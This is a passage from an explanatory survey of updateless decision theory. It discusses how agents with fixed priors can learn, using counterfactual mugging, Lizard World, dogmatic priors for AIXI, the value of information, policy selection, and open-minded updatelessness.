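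### The choice of machine and of axioms

Eisenstat's prior depends on μ, which someone has to choose, and the other constructions depend on similar choices about how to encode sentences or measure their length. The universal prior has the same problem. It gives a string of bits b the weight

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the shortest-form programs p that make a universal computer U print a string beginning with b. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the lengths depend on which operations U treats as basic. After ten zeros, one machine's prior might predict another zero, while a different machine's prior predicts a one.

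Defenders reply that the choice of universal computer stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so their priors differ by at most a constant factor and their predictions almost certainly converge. Neth answers that the universal prior is uncomputable and that its computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who wants a usable prior may therefore be unable to rely on convergence to show that the choice is harmless.

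The defence is weaker still for an updateless agent. Even if the priors converge, a translation program of 100 bits allows their initial weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30. An updating agent can overcome this difference as it learns, but an updateless agent keeps its initial weights, as it did with No-mega. If its designer also defines its utility through the universal prior, the choice of machine becomes part of its values.

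One forum commenter raised a more basic doubt about the axioms, suggesting that a theory such as Peano arithmetic is already updateful because it can incorporate the information that a sentence is true. If so, building updateless reasoning on it might be as futile as building it on probabilities that the agent has already updated. The commenter thought first-order logic, the standard system for stating such theories, might need to be replaced but had no idea what the replacement would be.

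Benson-Tilsen allows a thin prior to contain some mathematical facts from the start, because only facts that the agent learns later make it disagree with its earlier self. But the axioms of arithmetic already determine every digit of pi, so a designer who builds them in must also keep the prior from absorbing their consequences as the agent calculates the prior more precisely. Fallenstein and Kosoy do this by stopping the calculation at a fixed limit, and the choice of limit determines which truths the agent will treat like coin flips.

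## Can an agent with a fixed prior still learn?

An agent with a fixed prior can still follow a policy that responds to what it finds out. Dai's urn example showed this for observations. The same method often works for mathematical facts, and the dispute is over the cases where it fails.

### Learning through a policy

A commenter on Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) described a choice between two envelopes. One contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. A long computation would show which is which. Suppose the agent's prior says each envelope is equally likely to contain the $100.

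| Policy | Result if the $100 is in the left envelope | Result if it is in the right envelope | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left envelope | $100 | −$10,000 | −$4,950 |
| Open neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Run the computation and open the envelope it names | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If the agent has time to run the computation, it does so and opens the correct envelope. If it doesn't have time, it leaves both closed. An updateful agent would do the same. After the computation outputs "left", the updateless agent's prior still gives the right-hand envelope a probability of one half. This does no harm, because what the agent does after the output "left" doesn't affect what it would get after the output "right".

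In problems like this, we can write a policy's expected utility as a sum with a separate term for each finding o:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · E[u | o, π(o)].

If the utility after each finding depends only on the action taken after that finding, the best policy takes the best action for each one. Updating on a finding o removes the other findings' terms from the expected utility sum and divides the remaining term by P(o), which doesn't change which action is best. Choosing a policy in advance and choosing an action after updating can therefore differ only if the utility after one finding depends on what the agent would do after another. Demski calls this dependence, which occurs in counterfactual mugging, a cross-branch entanglement.

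### The same coin every week

Demski's post begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. After a coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is using the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent's behaviour after tails and paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent paid.

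Judged by the prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950 before discounting, whether the agent makes it in the first week or the thousandth. Demski assumes that the agent values money linearly and discounts later sums, so the total is finite. If each week counts for 1% less than the one before, paying only in the first week is worth $4,950, paying every week forever is worth $495,000, and skipping any week lowers the total. A UDT agent therefore pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has given away $10,000 and received nothing, even though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

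Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. For those who wouldn't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi and asks whether the digit's other value still seems just as real after years of payments.

Several commenters were not persuaded. One said that the repeated game resembles a single mugging with a recurring payment, and another asked how it differs from a mugging with higher stakes, since the agent learns nothing more about the coin after the first visit. A reader who was willing to pay every week in the coin version leaned towards never paying in the digit version, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with other things the reader knew. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. It makes the cost of paying more vivid, but anyone who accepts the argument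 for paying once can accept it every week.

### Lizard World

Demski's other argument concerns how an agent could come to have the right prior. A decision problem usually comes with probabilities, which theorists give the agent as its prior, as though it had just come into existence already knowing the odds. A more realistic agent has existed for some time and has gathered enough evidence to be confident that it faces a counterfactual mugging. It need not have met one before, since it could have watched other agents or relied on testimony. But even then, UDT recommends paying only if nothing else in the agent's original prior outweighs the benefit, and Demski finds that implausible.

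He imagines that the agent might have found itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, so they richly reward an agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory everywhere else, including on Earth. Their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, because the agent refuses Omega's offer in one world to earn a prize in another.

Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward there for an agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. Paying is then worth (1 − ε) × $4,950 and refusing is worth εR, so the agent refuses when

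εR > (1 − ε) × $4,950.

In Demski's example, ε = 1/2 and any reward above $4,950 is enough. At ε = 1/1,000, the lizards have to offer about $4.95 million, and at one in a million, about $4.95 billion. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough reward works at any positive ε.

The agent can see that it is on Earth and still refuse to pay Omega, for the lizards' sake. An agent that updated on its surroundings but not on the coin would ignore the lizards and pay. No-mega, which also rewards refusal, could change the agent's choice only if its probability were above about one third. A much less likely possibility, such as Lizard World, can change the choice if the reward is large enough.

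A UDT agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, such as the universal prior. But a broad prior also includes many strange worlds, some of which may reward or punish what the agent does here. An agent with a narrow prior that covers only Omega and its coin would avoid this problem and pay, but it could not discover that it was in any other situation. Demski concludes that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging only in a somewhat imaginary sense, because the agent must already have learned what problem it faces, and UDT does not ensure that it can.

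An agent with a fixed logical prior can give weight even to a Lizard World that is logically impossible. Suppose the agent initially gives a probability of one in a million to a false mathematical statement, and that if the statement were true, one of the programs on its list would produce a Lizard World. After disproving the statement, an agent that updates on mathematics can ignore that Lizard World, but an agent with a fixed logical prior keeps giving it the same weight.

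### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would require an agent to take account of what it has learned. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it had learned by time n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

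Learning-UDT also applies to n = 0, so from some time on, the agent's decisions have to be best by its original prior and by each later set of probabilities. This is impossible in the repeated mugging on one coin, because paying every week is best by P₀, while refusing is best by P₁, which includes the news of tails. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, an agent that always pays satisfies the condition. By any Pₙ, only the coins tossed up to time n are settled, so paying is the best response to all later ones. Learning-UDT thus allows the agent to be updateless about each new coin but rules out an entanglement that lasts forever.

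Eventual Learning instead lets the agent abandon its original prior. For example, suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, with t in weeks. In the repeated mugging on one coin, the agent pays for nine weeks and refuses from the tenth, when it starts to act on the news from week one. If the coin is new each week, the agent pays in week 100 because it acts on what it knew in week 10, which doesn't include the week 100 toss. An agent with f(t) = t also meets the condition, although it updates on everything immediately and never pays. Demski wants slower learning, so that the agent comes to pay when the coins are independent.

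An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT also satisfies Eventual Learning, apart from some early decisions. We can choose increasing times tₙ and let f(t) be the largest n for which tₙ has passed. In the other direction, Demski states that Eventual Learning and UDT together imply Learning-UDT. This seems to need a further assumption, because a choice can be best by the prior and by the latest beliefs but not by the beliefs in between. Suppose worlds A, B and C are equally likely, and an action gains $3 in A, loses $2 in B and gains $1 in C. The agent is in C, and rules out A first and then B. The action has an average gain of about $0.67 by the prior and $1 by the final beliefs, but an average loss of $0.50 by the beliefs held after ruling out only A. If the agent can repeatedly take this action after ruling out B, doing so every time can satisfy both UDT and Eventual Learning, but it violates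 Learning-UDT.

If we count proofs as things the agent learns, Eventual Learning conflicts with Slepnev's proposal. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning would refuse to pay Omega $100 if it had proved long ago that the digit is even, whereas Slepnev's agent would pay no matter how old its proof was. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what UDT can fail to do, and doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it. He leaves open whether any rich prior would let ordinary UDT satisfy Learning-UDT while still handling problems such as counterfactual mugging correctly.

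### Is a reason in the prior a good reason?

Demski has an imaginary critic give the main defence of UDT. The critic argues that UDT departs from the locally best action only when, according to the prior, the departure gains more in other possible worlds than it loses in this one. A rule that makes the agent eventually learn also makes it ignore such gains. If the rule works by updating, the agent is dynamically inconsistent and has an incentive to rebuild itself as an updateless agent. If it works by limiting the entanglements in the prior, the critic says that Demski is "simply advising people to be delusional" unless someone can explain why reality would conform to those limits.

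Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out Lizard Worlds or endless muggings on one coin, but he denies that a reason supplied by the prior is automatically good. He agrees that updateless choice does at least as well as updateful choice if the agent's prior can be trusted. In counterfactual mugging, we trust the prior because we are told that the coin is fair, but nobody has given us a similar assurance about everything in a broad prior.

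The critic replies that an agent has nothing better to trust, since its prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic cites Ben Levinstein's work on the practical value of beliefs, which suggests that an agent will expect its own probabilities to serve it best. Demski answers that this holds only in comparison with alternatives that the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are. She then satisfies the reflection principle,

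P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

which means that if she learned that Bob gives X a probability of y, she would do so too. She can treat her own future beliefs the same way.

The critic points out that when Alice learns Bob's probabilities, she can then use them by ordinary updating, so she doesn't need a new prior. But she would have to consider every set of probabilities Bob might have to choose an updateless policy in advance. Demski doubts that a mind can hold all the possible states of another mind as large as itself. This is a serious difficulty for an agent learning mathematics, because its later beliefs will result from far more calculation than it can do at the start.

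Demski's answer about self-modification is now less convincing. In 2024 he said that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would keep its own design, and he expected an agent with a broad prior to change itself out of ignorance. He argued that if he could see that UDT had trouble learning, a rational agent could too. Demski and colleagues have since proved their theorem about UDT 1.1, which holds for any prior, however broad. A UDT 1.1 agent that refuses Omega to please the lizards is doing what its prior recommends, so it sees no learning problem to correct. Demski's answer is still plausible for more limited agents, which can't work out the best policy in advance and may regard their early probabilities as guesses.

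### How much weight would strange worlds get?

Other defenders doubt that Lizard World is a special problem for UDT. One commenter gave the example of a Bayesian who updates, but who might start with a high probability that God, who never intervenes before death, will reward people afterwards for not eating apples. That person would avoid apples for life. The commenter argued that the prior is at fault in both cases, and that a reasonable prior would give such hypotheses little weight. On this view, working out what a reasonable prior contains is a task for philosophy and has little to do with whether the agent can learn.

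Demski replied that UDT faces both this problem and the lizards, and that an updateful agent has more ways to deal with the first. Evidence can lower the probability of a heaven or hell, a prior that favours simple hypotheses can penalise complicated gods, and a designer can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. None of this helps much against the lizards. Neither evidence nor feedback about value changes the weights that UDT uses. A preference for simplicity might not help either, because the lizards could reward updateful behaviour in all other worlds, and a hypothesis about them then wouldn't need to describe Earth.

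The advantage he claims for updating is smaller in the apple example. If God does nothing until people die, their experiences in life are the same as they would be without a God, so evidence can't separate the two hypotheses. But an updateful agent on Earth has evidence that it isn't in Lizard World, and can act on it.

Another commenter suggested that opposite rewards might cancel, since for every world that rewards refusing Omega, there could be one that rewards paying. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He now claimed only that, unless its prior was designed to avoid the problem, an agent with a broad prior would probably often be influenced more by such worlds than by what it knew about its own branch.

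The cancellation can be approximate, but it has to be closer when the rewards are larger. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of one in a million and offers $10 billion for refusing, and an opposite world offers the same amount for paying. The agent pays Omega if the opposite world is at least a little more than half as likely as Lizard World. If both rewards are $10 trillion, the agent pays only if the opposite world is at most about one part in 2,000 less likely than Lizard World. A limit on utility would be more reliable. If no reward could be worth more than $1 billion, a Lizard World with a probability of one in a million could not outweigh Omega's offer.

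A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gave another reply, that an agent with limited computing power gains more by thinking about worlds that are more likely and easier to analyse. Lizards with resources like ours would probably not bother to analyse us. If they had vastly more computing power, we could not predict what they wanted, so they would have little reason to try to influence us. Only a few worlds would then matter in practice, such as those in which people on the same planet face versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Demski similarly suspected that an agent with limited resources can believe in only finitely many specific entanglements at a time.

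This may explain why people can safely ignore lizards. It is less reassuring for an agent whose computing power keeps growing, because it could later analyse worlds it once had to leave out. The commenter accepted that the problem might return for a civilisation turning galaxies into computers.

### Universal priors that prevent exploration

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a version of the heaven-and-hell problem can arise even for an agent that updates. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter showed that for almost any behaviour, some universal prior would make AIXI persist in it.

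Their construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is a weighted average of all computable environments, and any computable policy π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They add an environment ν that looks exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The corresponding prior is called dogmatic. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) respectively. If the agent departs from π, it expects a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It therefore never departs from π as long as it expects more than ε from following it. With ε = 0.01, an expected reward of 0.02 is enough to keep the agent following π.

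Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and π gets only every third bit right. The agent will earn an average of 1/3, though guessing at random would earn 1/2. It does learn something, because its estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth, but it never tests the actions that would show its fear to be unfounded. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that there is no objective sense left in which AIXI is optimal, because its success depends on the choice of prior.

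The exception is environments where the agent can recover from any mistake. There, an agent that maximises expected reward learns to act optimally if it gives enough weight to the distant future.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its prior. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent repeatedly samples an environment from its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this to reduce the harm from bad priors. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reviews several agents that explore enough for their performance to approach the optimum in every computable environment.

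Exploration of this kind is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that such an agent must explore every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can meet a weak version of the standard by falling into a trap, because acting optimally is easy once nothing it does can improve its situation.

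A dogmatic prior harms an updateless agent too, because obeying π looks like the best policy at the start. Forced exploration could give AIXI the evidence it lacks to correct a dogmatic prior, but it can't fix the problem with Lizard World. An updateless agent on Earth may already have all the evidence it needs about where it is, but it still gives Lizard World its prior weight when choosing what to do.

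Forum contributors have also disagreed about whether a designer could avoid forced exploration by choosing the right prior. One argued that an agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, and that forced exploration can't rescue an agent whose prior includes possible disasters that the resulting evidence doesn't rule out. Another replied that even with a formula for the right prior, the agent could not immediately calculate what the formula implies. It would begin with rough estimates and would still have to learn before it could use the prior as intended.

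Learning theorists often assume that the environment contains no inescapable traps, since otherwise no agent can safely try everything. Demski suggests a similar assumption for UDT, that no branch can remain entangled with another forever. He thinks this assumption may be needed to prove that an updateless agent learns, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

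## How much should an agent learn before it fixes its prior?

An agent that fixes its prior at the start may keep acting for the sake of possibilities that it ruled out long ago. It could instead learn for a while before fixing its prior, but then it has to decide when to stop learning. A well-known theorem shows that free information can't make an agent's decisions worse on average, which suggests that it should never stop.

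### The value of free information

I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first see the result of an experiment that costs nothing. Let g(k, j) be the amount that result k contributes to the expected utility of act j. Then

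value of choosing now = max over j of Σ g(k, j), summed over all results k;

value of choosing after the result = Σ (max over j of g(k, j)), summed over all results k.

An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act to cover every possible result, while an agent that waits can pick the best act for the result it sees. Waiting therefore can't be worse, and it is better if different results would call for different acts.

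| Act | Contribution from a dark sky | Contribution from a clear sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Look first, then take the better act | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Without looking, the walker can do no better than 5, so looking at the sky is worth 1.

Skyrms extends the theorem to agents that learn without outside input, by thinking about a subject and perhaps having an insight. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning. The theorem therefore seems to give an agent as much reason to compute a digit of pi as to look at the sky.

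The proof assumes that the agent will update correctly and then choose the best act, and that learning doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it is already used up when he needs it.

Costello's test changes the situation by using up the match. Learning can also change the situation without any direct physical effect, if someone else responds to what the agent will know.

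### When knowing more earns less

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box, and stipulates that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer.

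An agent following evidential decision theory would decline to peek. It knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, taking only the opaque box without peeking is worth $600,000. Peeking and then taking both is worth 0.4 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $401,000. Good's theorem therefore fails for evidential decision theory. Skyrms shows that it holds for causal decision theory, under which an agent treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes whether or not it peeks.

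Looking inside the opaque box hurts an agent only if it will act on what it sees, so an agent that had settled on taking that box alone, whatever it saw, could look without losing anything.

In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent calculates what is in the opaque box instead of peeking. It can do this because it has much more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it. Once it knows what is in the box, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can't match the agent's calculations, but it can foresee in general terms that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that can't run the simulation, and that predictably takes only the opaque box, gets $1,000,000.

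Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) contrasts this problem with counterfactual mugging. Demski calls this problem an all-upside case, because an agent that ignores its simulation and takes one box collects the $1,000,000 itself. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, because the agent that pays loses money and the gain goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. The size of that gain depends entirely on the prior. An agent can thus have good reason to ignore some of its calculations even without settled odds for false mathematical statements. Demski suspects that a theory could handle all-upside cases with strong general guarantees, while mixed-upside cases will require compromise.

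### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a procedure that covers both kinds of case. It uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use its probabilities to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
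3. Pick the policy with the highest estimate, run the inductor for longer, and take the action that the policy returns.

The agent can use everything it later works out, but only in the way it approved early on. In many problems, the best policy is to take the action with the highest expected utility under the agent's later probabilities, and it then behaves like an updateful agent.

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the early inductor can't yet determine what is in the box, but it can estimate how the predictor will respond to each policy. It chooses to take one box, and the predictor can foresee this if it has enough power to follow the selection step. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only one, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average earnings. The agent also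 pays in a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, as long as computing the digit takes longer than the early run.

It is hard to decide how long the early run should be. If it is too short, the inductor's probabilities are still absurd and the agent may commit to a foolish policy. If it is too long, the inductor's probabilities already reveal the digit, or what is in the box. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it provides no principle for choosing the length. An agent that wants to pay on coins that are easier to compute has to choose its policy earlier, when it takes crazier possibilities seriously.

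A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* raises the case where the coin flip is replaced by whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, so the agent could apply any number of quick tests before choosing. Suppose Omega picks a random 100-digit number and asks for $100 if it isn't prime. If it were prime, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay when asked. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so paying loses about $56 on average. If the agent first checks that the number isn't divisible by 2 or 3, the chance that it is prime rises to about 1.3%, and paying gains about $32 on average. An agent that completes the test learns that the number isn't prime and refuses. As the agent thinks longer, it goes from refusing to paying and back to refusing, and the procedure gives no reason to stop at any particular point.

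It is also unclear whether an agent can tell that a coin is too hard for it. A commenter on the same post analysed an agent that can find only short proofs, facing a predictor that can find medium ones and a coin that only a long proof can settle. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. To work that out, it would have to know that the coin has no medium-length proof, and an agent too weak to prove the coin's value is also too weak to prove this. Someone replied that a logical inductor could guess from experience that such coins are hard, much as cryptographers assume that certain problems are. The agent could then spend a short, fixed time choosing a program to replace it. That program could compute the digit when offered a bet and still pay Omega. But the agent would choose its replacement using the inductor's early probabilities, so the choice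 could still be terrible.

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo proposed adding levels, so that an even shorter run would determine how to use the short run, which would determine how to use the long one. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that more levels give more protection against unwanted knowledge, but that the agent then knows less when it makes its earliest decision.

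Demski thinks that policy selection fails on one problem, however short the early run is. To find out what untested policies would earn, the agent occasionally tries one at random. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would be bad. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

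An earlier proposal of Demski's, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, needs no early run. The agent treats each problem as one of an infinite sequence and follows the strategy with the best average result so far. This assumes the agent already has a theory of counterfactuals for working out what other strategies would have earned. If Omega goes through the digits of pi in order, always paying earns an average of $4,950 a round. If the sequence contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, even though each meeting with Omega is the same as before. The designer still has to choose the sequence, which Demski concludes plays a role similar to UDT's prior.

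By 2018, such difficulties had led some contributors to question the goal itself. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that an agent could be updateless in full generality. Policy selection allows updatelessness only to a limited extent.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Another approach is to fix the prior over physical worlds and let the agent learn mathematics freely. In the notation used earlier for UDT 1.1, P stays fixed, while the mathematical intuition M is updated on every calculation the agent completes. The agent pays Omega after a physical coin toss, because it learns only which world it is in from seeing tails, but it refuses to pay if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin and the agent has computed that digit.

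One forum contributor called this the natural place to draw the line because they found the consequences of being updateless about logic horrifying. An agent that draws the line there never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the versions of Newcomb's problem common in practice. The contributor accepted that it would do badly in a world full of logical coins but saw no reason to expect such a world. If logical coins turned out to be common, the agent could bind itself in advance or build another agent to deal with them.

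A reply pointed out that the agent would have to choose how to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might choose badly. The approach also seems to lose money in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which doesn't require anyone to care about impossible worlds. The agent updates on the result of the simulation, because that result is a calculation, and then takes both boxes.

Calculation may also be hard to define. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no sharp line separates statements true because of what they mean from those true because of how the world is. The contributor answered that a designer can draw the line by specifying a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive. Whatever the agent works out internally then counts as calculation. But this can give odd results. An agent that reads "even" off a calculator's screen has made an observation,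 so it could still pay Omega, while an agent that does the same sum in its head would refuse.

Vanessa Kosoy holds a related view, that an agent should keep a prior about physics but learn about logic. She agrees with Demski that no agent can both stick perfectly to its prior and learn. As a standard, she proposes a no-regret condition, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best available policy over time. She believes this condition implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, which requires the agent to eventually act on each thing it has learned, but she leaves the proof to future work. If this approach is right, nobody has to write down a fixed logical prior, and Slepnev's agent makes a mistake when it pays after proving that the digit is even.

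### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that are unaware of a possibility rather than uncertain about it. For example, someone who doesn't know that a board game has a certain rule gives the rule no probability at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that early AI systems will hurry to commit themselves before thinking of everything important.

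Their solution is for the agent to revise its prior whenever it conceives of something new. It works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, out of those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new possibility and keep to its original plan.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, each of whom can dare or swerve. The predictor moves first but foresees Alice's policy. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if both dare. She plans to dare whatever happens, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what she does.

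| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability above 1/10 from the start, she should now swerve, whereas a closed-minded Alice would dare and risk a crash.

The main objection is that others can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal predictor that foresees Alice's reasoning can dare on purpose, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Against that predictor, she gets −1 instead of the 0 a closed-minded player would have got. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. Alice could refuse to act on new ideas that make her exploitable, but then she would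 have to keep daring against crazy predictors too. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation. In the comments on *Open minded updatelessness*, a reader, Dagon, objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, since it has become aware of opponents that its original plan left out.

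The agent also needs a method for setting the new prior. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If the agent thought A twice as likely as B before it conceived of C, it should still think so afterwards. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get, and critics point out that discovering C may be evidence about A and B.

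Adding hypotheses late can also interfere with learning. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an existing method for adding statistical hypotheses partway through learning loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's probabilities will come to agree with the true hypothesis. They propose a version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for future work, but their approach extends naturally to it. A proof that a digit is even doesn't introduce a new possibility, because the agent could conceive of both answers from the start. An open-minded agent could therefore keep even odds on the digit and pay Omega, as Slepnev wants. It would change its logical prior only if it acquired a concept it had lacked or found a better principle for assigning probabilities. One of the three later wrote that they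 had meant to allow revision on such philosophical grounds too.

Demski uses the name more broadly. The LessWrong reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the view as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This also covers an agent that decides on reflection that it should never have given Lizard World much weight. But the description leaves open which changes to allow.

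### Keeping the prior in the agent's state

In *Coherent Care*, Demski mentioned the remedy of storing the prior alongside the updated beliefs. The agent would then use its updated beliefs to recognise its situation and the stored prior to judge policies. After seeing tails, it could pay an Omega with a fair coin and refuse one whose coin nearly always lands tails, because the stored priors would differ even though the updated beliefs were the same. The stored prior could also change over time.

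An agent that stores its prior still has to decide when to change it. If every proof changes the prior, the agent is updateful about mathematics, and if no proof ever does, the agent is back to a fixed logical prior.

If an agent's prior can change, we also have to ask which changes the agent should guard against. Commenters on *Two Types of Updatelessness* discussed a problem in which Omega imagines the agent with a different prior, one that makes an incredibly unlikely world seem likely, and asks what that agent would do. One participant thought this unfair, since no agent can be expected to do well if Omega arbitrarily edits its mind, and suggested that an agent is reflectively inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes to its beliefs in normal operation. But in an agent that stores its prior, changes to the prior are part of normal operation. By this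 test, the agent would be reflectively inconsistent whenever it could foresee such a change and regretted the resulting decisions.

### Can a general rule separate safe updates from unsafe ones?

Each of these proposals needs a rule for which information may change the probabilities the agent acts on. Soto argued in 2024 that no fully general rule exists, because learning and strategic commitment conflict.

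An agent that learns everything and then decides which information to use can still be exploited if that decision depends on what it has learned. Others can foresee the dependence and take advantage of it, just as they could if the agent had simply updated. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is in effect deciding in ignorance, as an updateless agent would.

According to Soto, situations equivalent to counterfactual mugging are normal when agents bargain. In Chicken, if one player waits to see what the other does and swerves if the other dares, the other will always dare. Both players therefore have a reason to commit to daring before they look, though they crash if both do. They even have a reason to commit before they think about their opponent, because thinking can reveal facts that would tempt them to back down.

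An agent that knew exactly when each fact would matter could escape the trade-off. If it needed a digit of pi only to answer a quiz question, it could commit to computing the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it. Real agents don't know in advance which situations they will meet or which facts will help.

One commenter objected that a truly updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto's argument still applies in a different form. The past self has to decide which later choices should depend on which facts, and it may know too little to decide well. In the comments on policy selection, Soto made the same point about the length of the early run. An agent could be sure of stopping at the right moment only if it already knew which information it wanted, and knowing that would take either luck or long thought,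 which means updating on a great deal. Soto therefore recommends studying people's actual priors and environments, where most thinking may turn out to be safe.

When a commenter made a similar case against *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski replied that an agent facing a repeated offer can compromise by accepting only finitely many times, or some fraction of the time. It would then get part of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. In the weekly mugging on a single coin, with the same 1% discount as before, paying forever is worth $495,000 by the prior, and paying for ten weeks and then stopping is worth about $47,000. If the coin lands tails, the agent that stops after ten weeks loses about $960 instead of $10,000.

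The commenter answered that the choice is just as stark for each separate offer, and Demski saw no conflict between the two views. In the example, compromising reduces the benefit and the loss by the same proportion, so it limits the damage without removing the trade-off. To stop after ten weeks, an agent would need a reason beyond maximising expected utility by its prior, such as treating the two branches as parties to a bargain.

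The commenter also expected more from messier work on particular cases than from general theory. Demski thought that theorists could start from unrealistic assumptions and gradually relax them, since the essential picture often stays the same.

### Which beliefs should an agent trust?

The dispute over when to update is partly about whether an agent should trust its present beliefs over its later ones. Demski relied on the reflection principle to argue against his imaginary critic. Under this principle, an agent that learned its later probabilities would adopt them now.

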